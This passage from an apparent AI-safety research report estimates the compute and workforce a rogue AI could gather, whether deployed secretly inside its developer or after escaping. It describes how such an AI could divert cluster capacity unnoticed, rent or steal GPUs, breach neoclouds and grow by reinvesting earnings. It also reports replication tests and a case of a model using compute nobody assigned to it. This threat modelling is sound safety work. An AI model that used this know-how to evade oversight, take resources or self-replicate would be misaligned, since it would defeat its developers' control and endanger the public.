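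Karnofsky's estimate assumes much more hardware than any developer has now. To perform 10³⁰ operations in a year, a company would need about 16 million H100s running at their full rated speed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of a little over 13 million H100s to all its customers combined by the end of 2025. OpenAI had about a ninth of what the calculation requires.

Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each copy needs has held up better. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so at full speed it could run 20 of his copies. But chips that serve language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and Epoch AI assumes they achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed. At those rates, an H100 could run 1 to 6 copies, close to Milkweed's 2 workers and below Epoch AI's 15. However, Karnofsky deliberately chose a figure one-tenth of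 Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second. When Epoch AI used Cotra's central estimate, it calculated that OpenAI's inference compute could run about 100,000 workers, compared with the 7 million it had estimated by counting tokens.

Karnofsky also used the compute that trains a model to estimate how many copies its developer could run. That no longer works well, because the largest developers have much more hardware than one training run needs. Epoch AI notes that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time. On the other hand, current models often write long chains of reasoning before they act, so each task takes more compute than an estimate based on a fixed amount per copy suggests. The first AIs to match top experts may need a great deal of inference compute to do so, in which case a developer could run far fewer of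 them than Karnofsky expected.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar estimate for a nearer date. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matches the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027. A million instances at 10 times human speed would do as much work as 10 million at human speed, far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million. Amodei's estimate reaches Karnofsky's figure only at the top of its range, with several million instances running at 100 times human speed.

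Karnofsky also anticipated rogue internal deployment, though he didn't use the term. He suggested that AIs might find security holes in their company's servers and make it look as if they were all working on profitable projects while they used the server farm as a headquarters. He didn't estimate how much of the hardware they could take.

### What limits the share

A computing cluster normally has a scheduler, a program that assigns accelerators to the jobs waiting in a queue, and companies can set quotas that cap how much each person or team may use. An AI without escalated permissions would have to submit its work as somebody's job, so it would have to share that person's quota with their other work. An AI that could alter the scheduler or its records could take more, but it would then have to explain why accelerators with no listed job were drawing power and producing heat.

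Billing is probably a weak check on an AI that diverts its developer's compute. Cloud companies own nearly all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and OpenAI reportedly rents most of its share on long-term contracts. A customer that has reserved a block of accelerators generally pays for it whatever runs there, so an AI that diverted some of them would add little or nothing to the bill. Ordering more capacity would leave a clearer trail. The AI may also be unable to use some of the hardware, because permissions inside the developer don't necessarily extend to the cloud companies' systems. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 served its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, and a developer may have no power to reassign such machines.

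An AI could use idle capacity without displacing anyone. Epoch AI's figure of 5% to 30% compares the arithmetic that chips do with their theoretical maximum, so it doesn't mean that 70% or more of them are free. A chip at 10% may be fully occupied with moving data. Inference servers that aren't full are a more useful source of spare capacity, because they can serve more instances with the same chips. A developer that keeps enough servers for the busiest hour will have room on them at quieter times. Instances that used only this room would slow customers' requests slightly, and they would have to stop or move when demand rose.

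Research GPUs are usually in demand, so an AI that took a noticeable number of them would be taking them from people who had plans for them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI found that over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from the results of their attempts, fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss, and researchers told colleagues they were finding other uses for the compute.

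The same figures suggest how much compute could be diverted unnoticed. They imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the GPUs in those workloads and that the total, which OpenAI called "largely unchanged", fell by about 2%. A diversion of 1% would be half as large as that drop, but it would still be a substantial project by a company's own standards, since Anthropic put only about 6% of its research compute into safety work in a sample week in July. A diversion of 25% would take as many GPUs as all the Astra-class work had used, and a large group of researchers would notice that their GPUs were missing.

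## Estimates from prices and crime: the workforce after escape

Researchers can count the chips in a developer's datacenters, but they have no escaped model to measure, so their estimates of the external workforce have to start from rental prices and from how much computing criminals have stolen. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) notes that AI agents have already broken out of the environments meant to contain them and broken into other organisations' computers, but in October 2026 he still classed full escape as hypothetical.

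### The smallest deployment that could run

An escaped model would first need enough GPUs to run one copy of itself, but developers of the leading closed models don't publish how large those models are. If such a model had ten trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 5 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would take up 63 H100s. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, is a tenth of that size. It fits on seven H100s, and a single server usually has eight.

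Eight servers have 64 H100s, which leaves 120 gigabytes for the instances' working memory. With Kimi K2.6, about a dozen long-running agents fit in 58 gigabytes, so about 25 would fit in 120, and probably fewer with a larger model. A ninth server would raise the number of agents to nearly 160 for an eighth more money. A practical setup would therefore use somewhat more than the minimum, perhaps 72 to 96 accelerators.

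The servers also need a connection to each other, but it doesn't have to be exceptionally fast. Each server can hold a consecutive group of the model's layers and pass its result to the next server. For a model this large, the result might be 32 kilobytes per token, so a link that carries a gigabyte per second could handle about 30,000 tokens per second, counting both input and output. The operator would lose some speed compared with using more tightly linked chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, many large models run best on systems like Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 chips tightly enough to work almost as one.

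Renting the oldest chips isn't the cheapest way to hold a big model in memory. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the posted prices of 75 companies that rent out accelerators. The table combines its median on-demand prices for November 2026 with each chip's memory.

| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Chips needed for 5 terabytes | Price per chip-hour | Price per hour for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
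| H100 | 80 | 63 | $3.92 | $247 |
| H200 | 141 | 36 | $4.61 | $166 |
| B300 | 288 | 18 | $9.32 | $168 |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 24 | 209 | $0.48 | $100 |

The newer chips cost more, but each holds so much more of the model that the total cost is a third lower. They are also harder to get. Sarı could confirm that a chip was available for only 10% of B300 listings, compared with 30% for the H100 and 57% for the RTX 4090. The RTX 4090's low price is misleading because a model split into 209 pieces would spend much of its time passing data between them.

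### What the rent comes to

The assumed price of $2.50 per accelerator-hour keeps the arithmetic simple, but it was a little low by late 2026. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The next table shows a year's rent at the assumed price, the transaction price and Sarı's on-demand price. Its two larger sizes are 1% and 25% of a developer's 500,000-accelerator site.

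| Accelerators | Instances at 4 per accelerator | At $2.50 | At $2.74 | At $3.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | $1.4 million | $1.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | $110 million | $120 million | $172 million |
| 125,000 | 500,000 | $2.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.3 billion |

The smallest of these is a normal expense for a startup, and a single successful fraud could cover it. A deployment of 5,000 accelerators would need the income of a medium-sized company. The largest would cost $2.7 billion a year, about a quarter of what CoreWeave earns annually at its second-quarter 2026 rate. CoreWeave is the biggest of the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* reports that it took in $2.58 billion that quarter. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend $50 billion on compute this year, so the largest deployment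 would cost only about 5% of that. An AI inside the developer's datacenter could use a quarter of a site without paying any of this.

Money alone might not be enough to secure compute. In early 2026, when SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, almost exactly the number the 5-terabyte model would occupy, half of the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. The shortage extended to China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 unit in September and found no seller. If a unit is a server with eight chips, the offer was roughly $2.40 per accelerator-hour.

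An escaped model would also have difficulty with the rental terms. Most rentals run for at least six months, and since supply tightened, providers can demand longer contracts and more of the payment upfront. In July, SemiAnalysis described startups with plenty of cash that had to accept larger prepayments or longer contracts than they wanted, and still rented fewer GPUs than they needed. An escaped AI would compete with those startups for the same chips, and it would have no credit history.

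### Who checks the customers

In principle, enough hardware is available to rent for any of these deployments. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that at most about 9 million H100-equivalents could be available commercially. Even 125,000 accelerators would be 1.4% of that. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, but it also counts dozens of neoclouds besides CoreWeave, and an escaped model would need only one willing provider.

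Governments have little idea who rents compute. In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that the United States make compute providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* still argues that the government needs such a scheme to know how China uses rented compute.

China's access to Nvidia chips gives some sense of how much hardware can reach customers whom the US government would rather exclude. Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but the companies can legally rent them abroad. According to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Reported rentals by Chinese customers total about 670,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates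 that smugglers had brought a similar amount into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Those figures are far above the 5,000 accelerators in the middle case, so neither the rental market nor the export controls would reliably stop a deployment of that size. The figures are weaker evidence about what an AI could do by itself. Alibaba and ByteDance have bank accounts and staff, and they broke no law by renting. Smugglers can inspect a crate and sign for it. An escaped model would have to hire or deceive people to do such things, and any of them could report it or steal from it.

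The provider also keeps control of anything it rents out. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* notes that providers can measure each customer's use through ordinary billing and can cut off access at any stage. A customer with 64 accelerators looks like any other small AI company, but one with 125,000 H100s (equal to about 50,000 GB300s) would need around 100 megawatts. Most customers for contracts that large are AI labs, which usually sign for four or five years and often help design the cluster. It's hard to imagine a provider signing one without finding out who the customer was. A hidden renter could get around this by spreading its purchases over many providers, but each independent cluster would need at least 64 accelerators to run the 5-terabyte model, so a hundred clusters would need at least 6,400.

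### What criminals have managed to steal

Cryptocurrency miners have been stealing cloud computing for years, and a few court cases show how much they can take. Charles O. Parks III pleaded guilty in 2024 to defrauding two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million of computing over several months in 2021. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, $3.5 million would buy 1.4 million hours, or about 240 accelerators for eight months, enough to run nearly four replicas of the 5-terabyte model. Parks got less computing than this because cloud companies charged more per unit of computing in 2021.

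Parks mined only about $1 million of cryptocurrency with it. At list prices his business would have lost more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, so it was profitable only because he didn't pay for the computing. An escaped model that stole its compute could likewise keep running on work that earned too little to cover the rent.

Police can take a long time to catch people who hijack cloud accounts. In January 2024, officers in Ukraine arrested a man they suspected of mining more than $2 million of cryptocurrency through hijacked accounts, a year after the cloud company had told Europol about them. But the company can close a hijacked account as soon as it discovers the hijacking, and the thief then has to find another.

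Stolen machines are also much better suited to mining than to running a large model. Mining splits into pieces that any computer can work on alone, so when an owner notices and cleans one machine, the miner loses only that machine's output. A large model needs dozens of accelerators at the same time, close enough together to exchange data for every token. A criminal who mines successfully on ten thousand hijacked office computers may be unable to run even one replica on them.

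A model split across home PCs would be extremely slow. Suppose an AI spread its 5 terabytes over 209 gaming PCs, each with an RTX 4090, and a message took 50 milliseconds to get from one PC to the next. Each token would have to pass through all of them, which would take more than ten seconds, so a command of 100 tokens would take 17 minutes. The PCs could increase their total output by working on many agents' tokens in the meantime. But a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could send only about 80 tokens per second at 32 kilobytes each, which would limit the whole chain to that rate. Epoch AI estimates that one GB200-class chip running Kimi K2.6 produces at least 150 tokens per second. Whenever somebody switched off a PC, the chain would also stop until a replacement had downloaded that PC's part of the model.

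Smaller models do better. Kimi K2.6 would need 21 such cards and take about a second per token, and a model small enough to fit on one card wouldn't need the network. An escaped AI might use small models as assistants on hijacked PCs, but it would have to keep its own weights on better hardware.

This limits how much a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, would add to the workforce. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). Such a botnet could do enormous damage, and a few replicas in a datacenter might be enough to direct it, but most of its machines would be useless for running more replicas.

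An escaped AI might instead break into a neocloud. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote in 2026 that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity" and that the next agents to go rogue would try to take one over to run more copies. CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of datacenters. By SemiAnalysis' ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, that is enough power for about 400,000 of them, nearly as many chips as Colossus 2 has, although much of CoreWeave's hardware is older. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI cloud companies Lightning AI and Fireworks among the victims of recent breaches. These breaches show that such companies are vulnerable, but they are little help in estimating how much compute an AI could take, because a breach of a company's data doesn't give the intruder control of its accelerators.

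A hijacked neocloud would also be hard to keep. When a provider has rented out nearly all its accelerators, almost any that an intruder takes will belong to a paying customer's rental, and the customer will complain. Idle machines would be safer to take, but the shortage means there are few of them. As with a rogue internal deployment, the AI would have a lot of hardware, but the owner would know where it was and could turn it off.

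### Growth from earnings

A small deployment could become large if it earned more than its rent and spent the difference on more accelerators. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes this as two connected loops. In the first, an agent earns money and pays its running costs. In the second, once its savings exceed a set replication budget, it rents another machine and starts an offspring there, which can also earn and reproduce.

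A simple model shows how fast this could go. Let e be what one instance earns per hour and c what it costs per hour, and suppose the operator always keeps the rent paid up for a time τ in advance. Starting one more instance takes an advance payment of cτ. Each existing instance contributes a profit of e − c per hour towards it, so it takes cτ / (e − c) hours to pay for one more. If the operator reinvests all the profit, the workforce grows exponentially at the rate

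**g = (e − c) / (cτ)**

and doubles every 0.69 / g.

| Earnings per instance | Doubling time, rent paid one month ahead | Doubling time, rent paid one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the cost | 11 days | 4 months |
| Twice the cost | 21 days | 8 months |
| 10% more than the cost | 7 months | 7 years |
| Equal to the cost | no growth | no growth |

The prepayment affects growth as much as the profit does. If a provider demands a year's rent in advance instead of a month's, the workforce grows twelve times more slowly, even if the provider doesn't suspect the customer. An operator that paid only at the start of each term could grow up to twice as fast as the formula suggests, because it could first spend the money for its next renewals on new instances. It would then struggle to pay for those renewals if its income fell.

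The formula leaves out shutdowns. If providers close a fraction s of the accounts each month, the workforce grows at g − s, since each closure removes the instances and the rent already paid for them. If earnings are 10% above cost and rent is paid a month ahead, g is 10% a month, and closing a tenth of the accounts each month would stop growth. If earnings are twice the cost, g is 100% a month, and the same closures would only slow growth to 90%. A larger deployment spends more and leaves more traces, so s would probably rise as the workforce grows.

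The model also assumes that the operator can buy compute in any quantity, which isn't true at first. Renting 64 accelerators at $2.50 an hour each costs about $117,000 a month, and the escaped AI must raise that money before it has any accelerators to earn with. It might use money it stole or earned while still running at its developer, or persuade somebody to pay.

Current prices suggest that earnings could exceed costs by a wide margin at first. With four instances per accelerator, an instance costs 63 cents an hour. If it generated 50 tokens per second and sold them at $10 per million, the price that Epoch AI used for GPT-5, it would earn $1.80 an hour, nearly three times its cost. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites a less profitable business, an AI agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, nearly twice the cost of an instance. However,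 64 accelerators cost about $27,000 a week, so the operator would need at least 134 agents earning that much. Together they would publish more than a quarter of a million posts a week, and there is no reason to expect readership to grow in proportion.

### Why the profits would shrink

Legitimate companies can rent the same chips and run models that do much of the same work. While an hour of AI labour sells for more than it costs to produce, they have a reason to produce more. The added supply lowers e, and the added demand for accelerators raises c. Both effects narrow the gap between e and c, and growth stops when the gap closes. Redwood Research's argument about rogue AIs competing for the same victims and rentable chips is another case of this. If earlier rogue AIs have already driven e down to c, a newly escaped model can pay for its initial copies but can't add more.

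Chip rents have been rising quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H200 rents had risen 160% since January 2026 and H100 rents 35%, citing figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In September, the neocloud Nebius announced price increases of 17% to 21% on selected Nvidia chips, according to Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. If an instance earned 30% more than it cost to run, a 20% rent increase would leave it earning only 8% more than its new cost, and the workforce would grow at little more than a quarter of its former rate.

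SemiAnalysis expects accelerator rents to keep rising, because companies can get five to ten times as much value from AI tools as they pay for them. On that view, rents will tend towards what the most productive legitimate users can afford. An escaped model doing ordinary freelance work would be bidding against companies whose agents worked on valuable products and whose customers trusted them. It would also have costs that those companies don't, such as paying intermediaries and replacing accounts that providers had closed.

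However, e can stay above c. A model clearly better than anything else on the market could command higher prices until its rivals caught up. Crime doesn't face the same competition, because law-abiding companies don't practice extortion, though victims and banks adapt to it. Prices may also take months or years to adjust. The shortage of early 2026 shows that chip supply can lag well behind demand, and anyone who already holds accelerators on an old contract can then earn far more than they pay. With rent paid a month ahead and earnings at twice the cost, a year would be long enough for 17 doublings, but the operator couldn't find enough chips. That many doublings would turn 64 accelerators into more than 8 million, close to the estimated maximum for the whole rental market, and the operator's own purchases would drive up the price long before that.

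Ånestrand's Rogue Replication Timeline, the variation on *AI 2027*, is a story about a growing population of rogue AIs, so its numbers are assumptions. The rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 after the release of a capable open model, and reach about 100,000 instances by November and 1 million by April 2027. Between those dates the population doubles every month and a half. In the growth model, doubling that fast would require earnings nearly 50% above cost if rent were due a month ahead. About 70% of the early instances exist to make money, and many of them start with funds from the people who launched them.

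At four instances per accelerator, a million instances would occupy 250,000 accelerators and cost about $5.5 billion a year, more than half of CoreWeave's annualized second-quarter revenue. Renting that many is possible but would certainly affect the rental market. In the scenario, governments respond by requiring thorough identity checks. Many of the AIs get past them by hacking or finding human helpers, but growth still slows, and the population reaches only 1.7 million by mid-2027. These AIs have many different aims, and no single AI or group controls them all, so their total number is a poor guide to the workforce that one escaped model could direct.

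### The two situations side by side

The durations in the next table are rough judgements, because no full-scale case of any of the three exists.

| | Rogue internal deployment | Escaped model that rents | Escaped model that steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest size | A few chips, or spare room on a server that already holds the weights | 8 H100s for a trillion weights, 64 for ten trillion | The same, and the chips must be close together |
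| Larger size | 5,000 to 125,000 accelerators, or 20,000 to 500,000 instances | Perhaps thousands of accelerators; 5,000 cost at least $110 million a year | Hundreds, going by past frauds; tens of thousands if it takes over a neocloud |
| Growth | Takes a larger share of a stock that the developer keeps enlarging | (e − c) / (cτ), less the rate of shutdowns | As fast as it finds new victims and loses old ones |
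| What ends it | The developer notices | It can't pay, or its providers close the accounts | The owners notice |
| Duration | Hours to months | Months to years | Days for a large theft, months for small ones |

To compare cumulative labour, let the internal deployment have a constant workforce Wᵢ for a time Tᵢ, so that its total is Wᵢ × Tᵢ. An escaped model that starts with W₀ instances and grows at the net rate g has done W₀ × (exp(gT) − 1) / g by time T. It overtakes the internal deployment when

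**T > (1/g) × ln(1 + g × Wᵢ × Tᵢ / W₀)**

Suppose the internal deployment lasts 30 days, and the escaped model starts with 64 accelerators and 256 instances, assuming four instances per accelerator. If those instances were long-running agents, 256 of them would need more memory than 64 H100s have to spare.

| Internal deployment, 30 days | Time to match it with no growth | Doubling every year | Doubling every 60 days |
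|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips (32 instances) | 4 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| 1% of the site (20,000) | 6.4 years | 2.4 years | 9.5 months |
| 25% of the site (500,000) | 160 years | 6.8 years | 18.5 months |

An escaped model that can get enough hardware to run at all would quickly do more work than an internal deployment the size of one employee's compute allowance. To do more than an internal deployment using 1% of a site, it would have to grow or last for years. To match one using 25% within 18.5 months, it would have to reach about 43,000 accelerators by the end of that period, at a rent of $950 million a year, without shutdowns slowing its growth. A sponsor with its own datacenters would remove most of these limits, since the escaped model could start with thousands of accelerators and pay no rent.

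The comparison depends on how long the internal deployment stays hidden. If the 1% case ran for a year instead of a month, an escaped model that doubled every 60 days would need about 16 months to pass it. If the developer found it after two days, the escaped model would need about three months.

The internal deployment also has its full workforce from the first day, when its weights are among the best in the world and defenders may not know that anything is wrong. An escaped model whose workforce keeps doubling does about half of its total work in the last doubling period, so if it doubles every 60 days, shutting it down two months earlier would cut that total roughly in half. By the end, it may be using weights that are a year and a half old, against defenders who have had newer models for months.

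## Tests of how much compute current models can obtain

An escaped model can only grow its workforce if it can earn money, get hold of machines and install itself on them. Researchers have tested current models on all of these tasks, and METR has assessed how much compute models could take inside the companies that built them. Nobody has yet observed a model sustaining a large workforce, either inside its developer or after escaping, so the tests are better evidence of whether an AI could obtain a few accelerators than of whether it could obtain thousands.

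### Inside the developer

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and private information about how its staff used and monitored AI. The report concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

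80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video explainer from a careers-advice organisation, reports that an agent could take roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for could use. At Anthropic, that was enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside the company working out what a misaligned Claude could get away with. He thought such a model would probably get caught within days, or weeks at most, because it would have to take many actions to accomplish anything substantial, and any of them could give it away.

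The number of workers one replica represents depends on the model's size. By the earlier estimates, a model with a trillion weights needs 8 H100s and one with ten trillion needs 64. At four instances per accelerator, a replica would run 32 instances of the smaller model or 256 of the larger. In three weeks, 256 instances would do about 5,400 days of work. A deployment using 1% of a 500,000-accelerator site would do more than a hundred times as much in a month.

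The finding is consistent with the earlier estimate of about 120 GB200-class research chips per employee, since one replica would need 3 to 27 of them.

To run a replica, an AI needs its own weights as well as enough compute. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people have to approve access to model weights, so an agent might have the accelerators but not its weights. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule in May 2026, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta or xAI. An agent without its own weights could still run an open model, but its workers would probably be less capable.

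Growing beyond one replica would be much harder. The agent would have to keep several machines running for weeks, coordinate the agents on them and leave consistent records in case anybody investigated. METR found that agents often made errors of judgement that a competent person would be unlikely to make, especially on tasks where they couldn't make many small attempts with quick feedback on each. A hidden deployment is such a task because one failed attempt can end it.

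METR also looked at why a model might seek more compute. In one case, an evaluator told Claude Opus 4.6 to query GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scoring covered only its answers, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. It obtained very little compute and used it for its task. But agents often work under compute limits, and if training rewards them for finishing tasks despite those limits, they may learn to look for compute that nobody assigned to them.

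The figure of one replica depends on one researcher's work at one company, and METR describes the wider assessment as a pilot. Companies could redact private information or withdraw partway through without public notice. METR stands by its conclusions, though it acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were weakly supported and not very relevant. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

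### Earning money

An escaped model that rents its hardware has to earn at least enough to pay the rent. In another test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of its four runs.

With that result, an escaped model would run out of money quickly. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, $5,000 would run a ten-trillion-weight model on 64 accelerators for 31 hours. It could run a trillion-weight model on 8 accelerators for about ten days.

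Four runs are too few to show that the model could never earn anything. If it had a 50% chance of success in each run, it would fail all four one time in sixteen. Four days is also a short time to start a business, and many people would earn nothing in that time. An escaped model could try many businesses or frauds at once, and would need only one of them to pay well. The blog-writing agent that earned about $200 in a week shows that some agents can make a little money.

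Longer experiments have also gone badly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put one in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The agent bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet, then offered them for sale to customers, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. METR's finding about feedback may explain some of this, because a coding agent can rerun its program within seconds, while an agent running a shop may wait weeks to learn that its stock isn't selling.

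### Copying onto other people's machines

A model that steals computing power doesn't need customers, but it has to break into machines and run itself on them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested both steps together. The researchers told an agent to break into a named web server, find login details there, and use them to install a working model with the software it needs to act as an agent. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

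The Qwen models in the experiment have public weights, so each could copy itself. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
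| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
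| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 29 | 81% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and if refusals count as failures, its rate falls from 33% to 15%. Opus 4.6 rarely refused, so its rate falls only to 72%.

The Claude models improved by getting better at installing the copy, since they could already break in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5 also took control every time but still failed in most runs, often because the model it had installed didn't respond. For an escaped model, setting up an inference server may therefore have been a bigger obstacle than breaking into a machine, at least until early 2026.

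Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. It rented four machines from three cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single prompt. The model broke into the second machine and installed itself there, and each new copy did the same to the next machine until all four had the model. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each machine had one accelerator, so the chain had reached four accelerators when the researchers stopped it.

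Such chains were uncommon in the larger set of runs. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first target, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, with the researchers restarting it from a successful copy each time. Multiplying the rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three steps with one attempt at each. A real replicator could retry after a failure, so its odds would be better.

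### The simulated 13,000 copies

Palisade extended its measurements with a public simulator, which chains successful copies together and assumes they never run out of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the Opus simulation produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. Palisade presents this as an upper limit, not a realistic estimate.

A simple calculation gives about the same number. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, the number of copies multiplies by 1.81 each round. After sixteen rounds, or twelve hours, one copy would have become about 13,000 (1.81¹⁶).

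But in the experiment, Opus made copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. If every copy had that success rate, the same calculation would give 1.19¹⁶, or about 16 replicas after twelve hours. The larger number assumes that each copy is as good at replicating as Opus.

Copies of Opus would spread more slowly because they would probably be much larger. At 100 megabytes per second, Qwen's 119 gigabytes take 20 minutes to transfer. The 5 terabytes of a ten-trillion-weight model would take 14 hours, so the first copy would be unfinished when the simulation ended. Each copy would also need 64 H100s, so 13,000 copies would need 832,000. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two H100s per copy, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000, about 5% of the number of accelerators at the 500,000-accelerator site. Even the upper limit for a much smaller model is therefore well below the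 largest internal case.

The assumption of unlimited targets is also very generous. Each machine in the experiment had suitable accelerators, enough disk space and a single, fairly easy vulnerability, with none of the usual layers of defence. The researchers explicitly told the agents to replicate and told them which machine to attack. Palisade thinks finding servers with accelerators that an agent can both reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares many of these test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results against a company with even moderate monitoring.

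Companies might be slow to detect an agent that has broken in. Palisade cites a median of 10 days to discover an intrusion, enough time for about 320 attempts at 45 minutes each. But that figure covers all kinds of intrusions, and an owner would probably notice missing accelerators sooner.

### Buying compute and keeping it

Palisade's agents didn't have to open an account or pay for anything. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published in 2025, includes those steps. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying them on new hardware, and persisting there. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups.

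AISI later tracked how models did on 11 of these evaluations, which include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did best at obtaining compute and money, and worst at replicating onto the compute and keeping access to it. Palisade's results suggest that Opus 4.6 is much better than those models at installing a copy on the compute. They don't show whether it could keep its access, because the experiment ended soon after each copy started working.

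Models do well at obtaining money on RepliBench, yet Opus 4.7 made none in four days. A likely reason for the difference is that a RepliBench task is a simplified step with a definite right outcome, such as completing a purchase, while making a profit also requires customers who want what the model sells. A model could therefore be good at buying an hour of compute and still have no way to pay for the next month.

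Success on separate tasks is also weak evidence that a model could complete a whole attempt. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI considers the models it tested unlikely to self-replicate in the real world, and even a perfect score wouldn't establish that a model could do so or would try.

The evidence is mixed on whether models would try to replicate. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. An escaped model would face that kind of pressure whenever it ran short of hardware.

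### Small models on cheap devices

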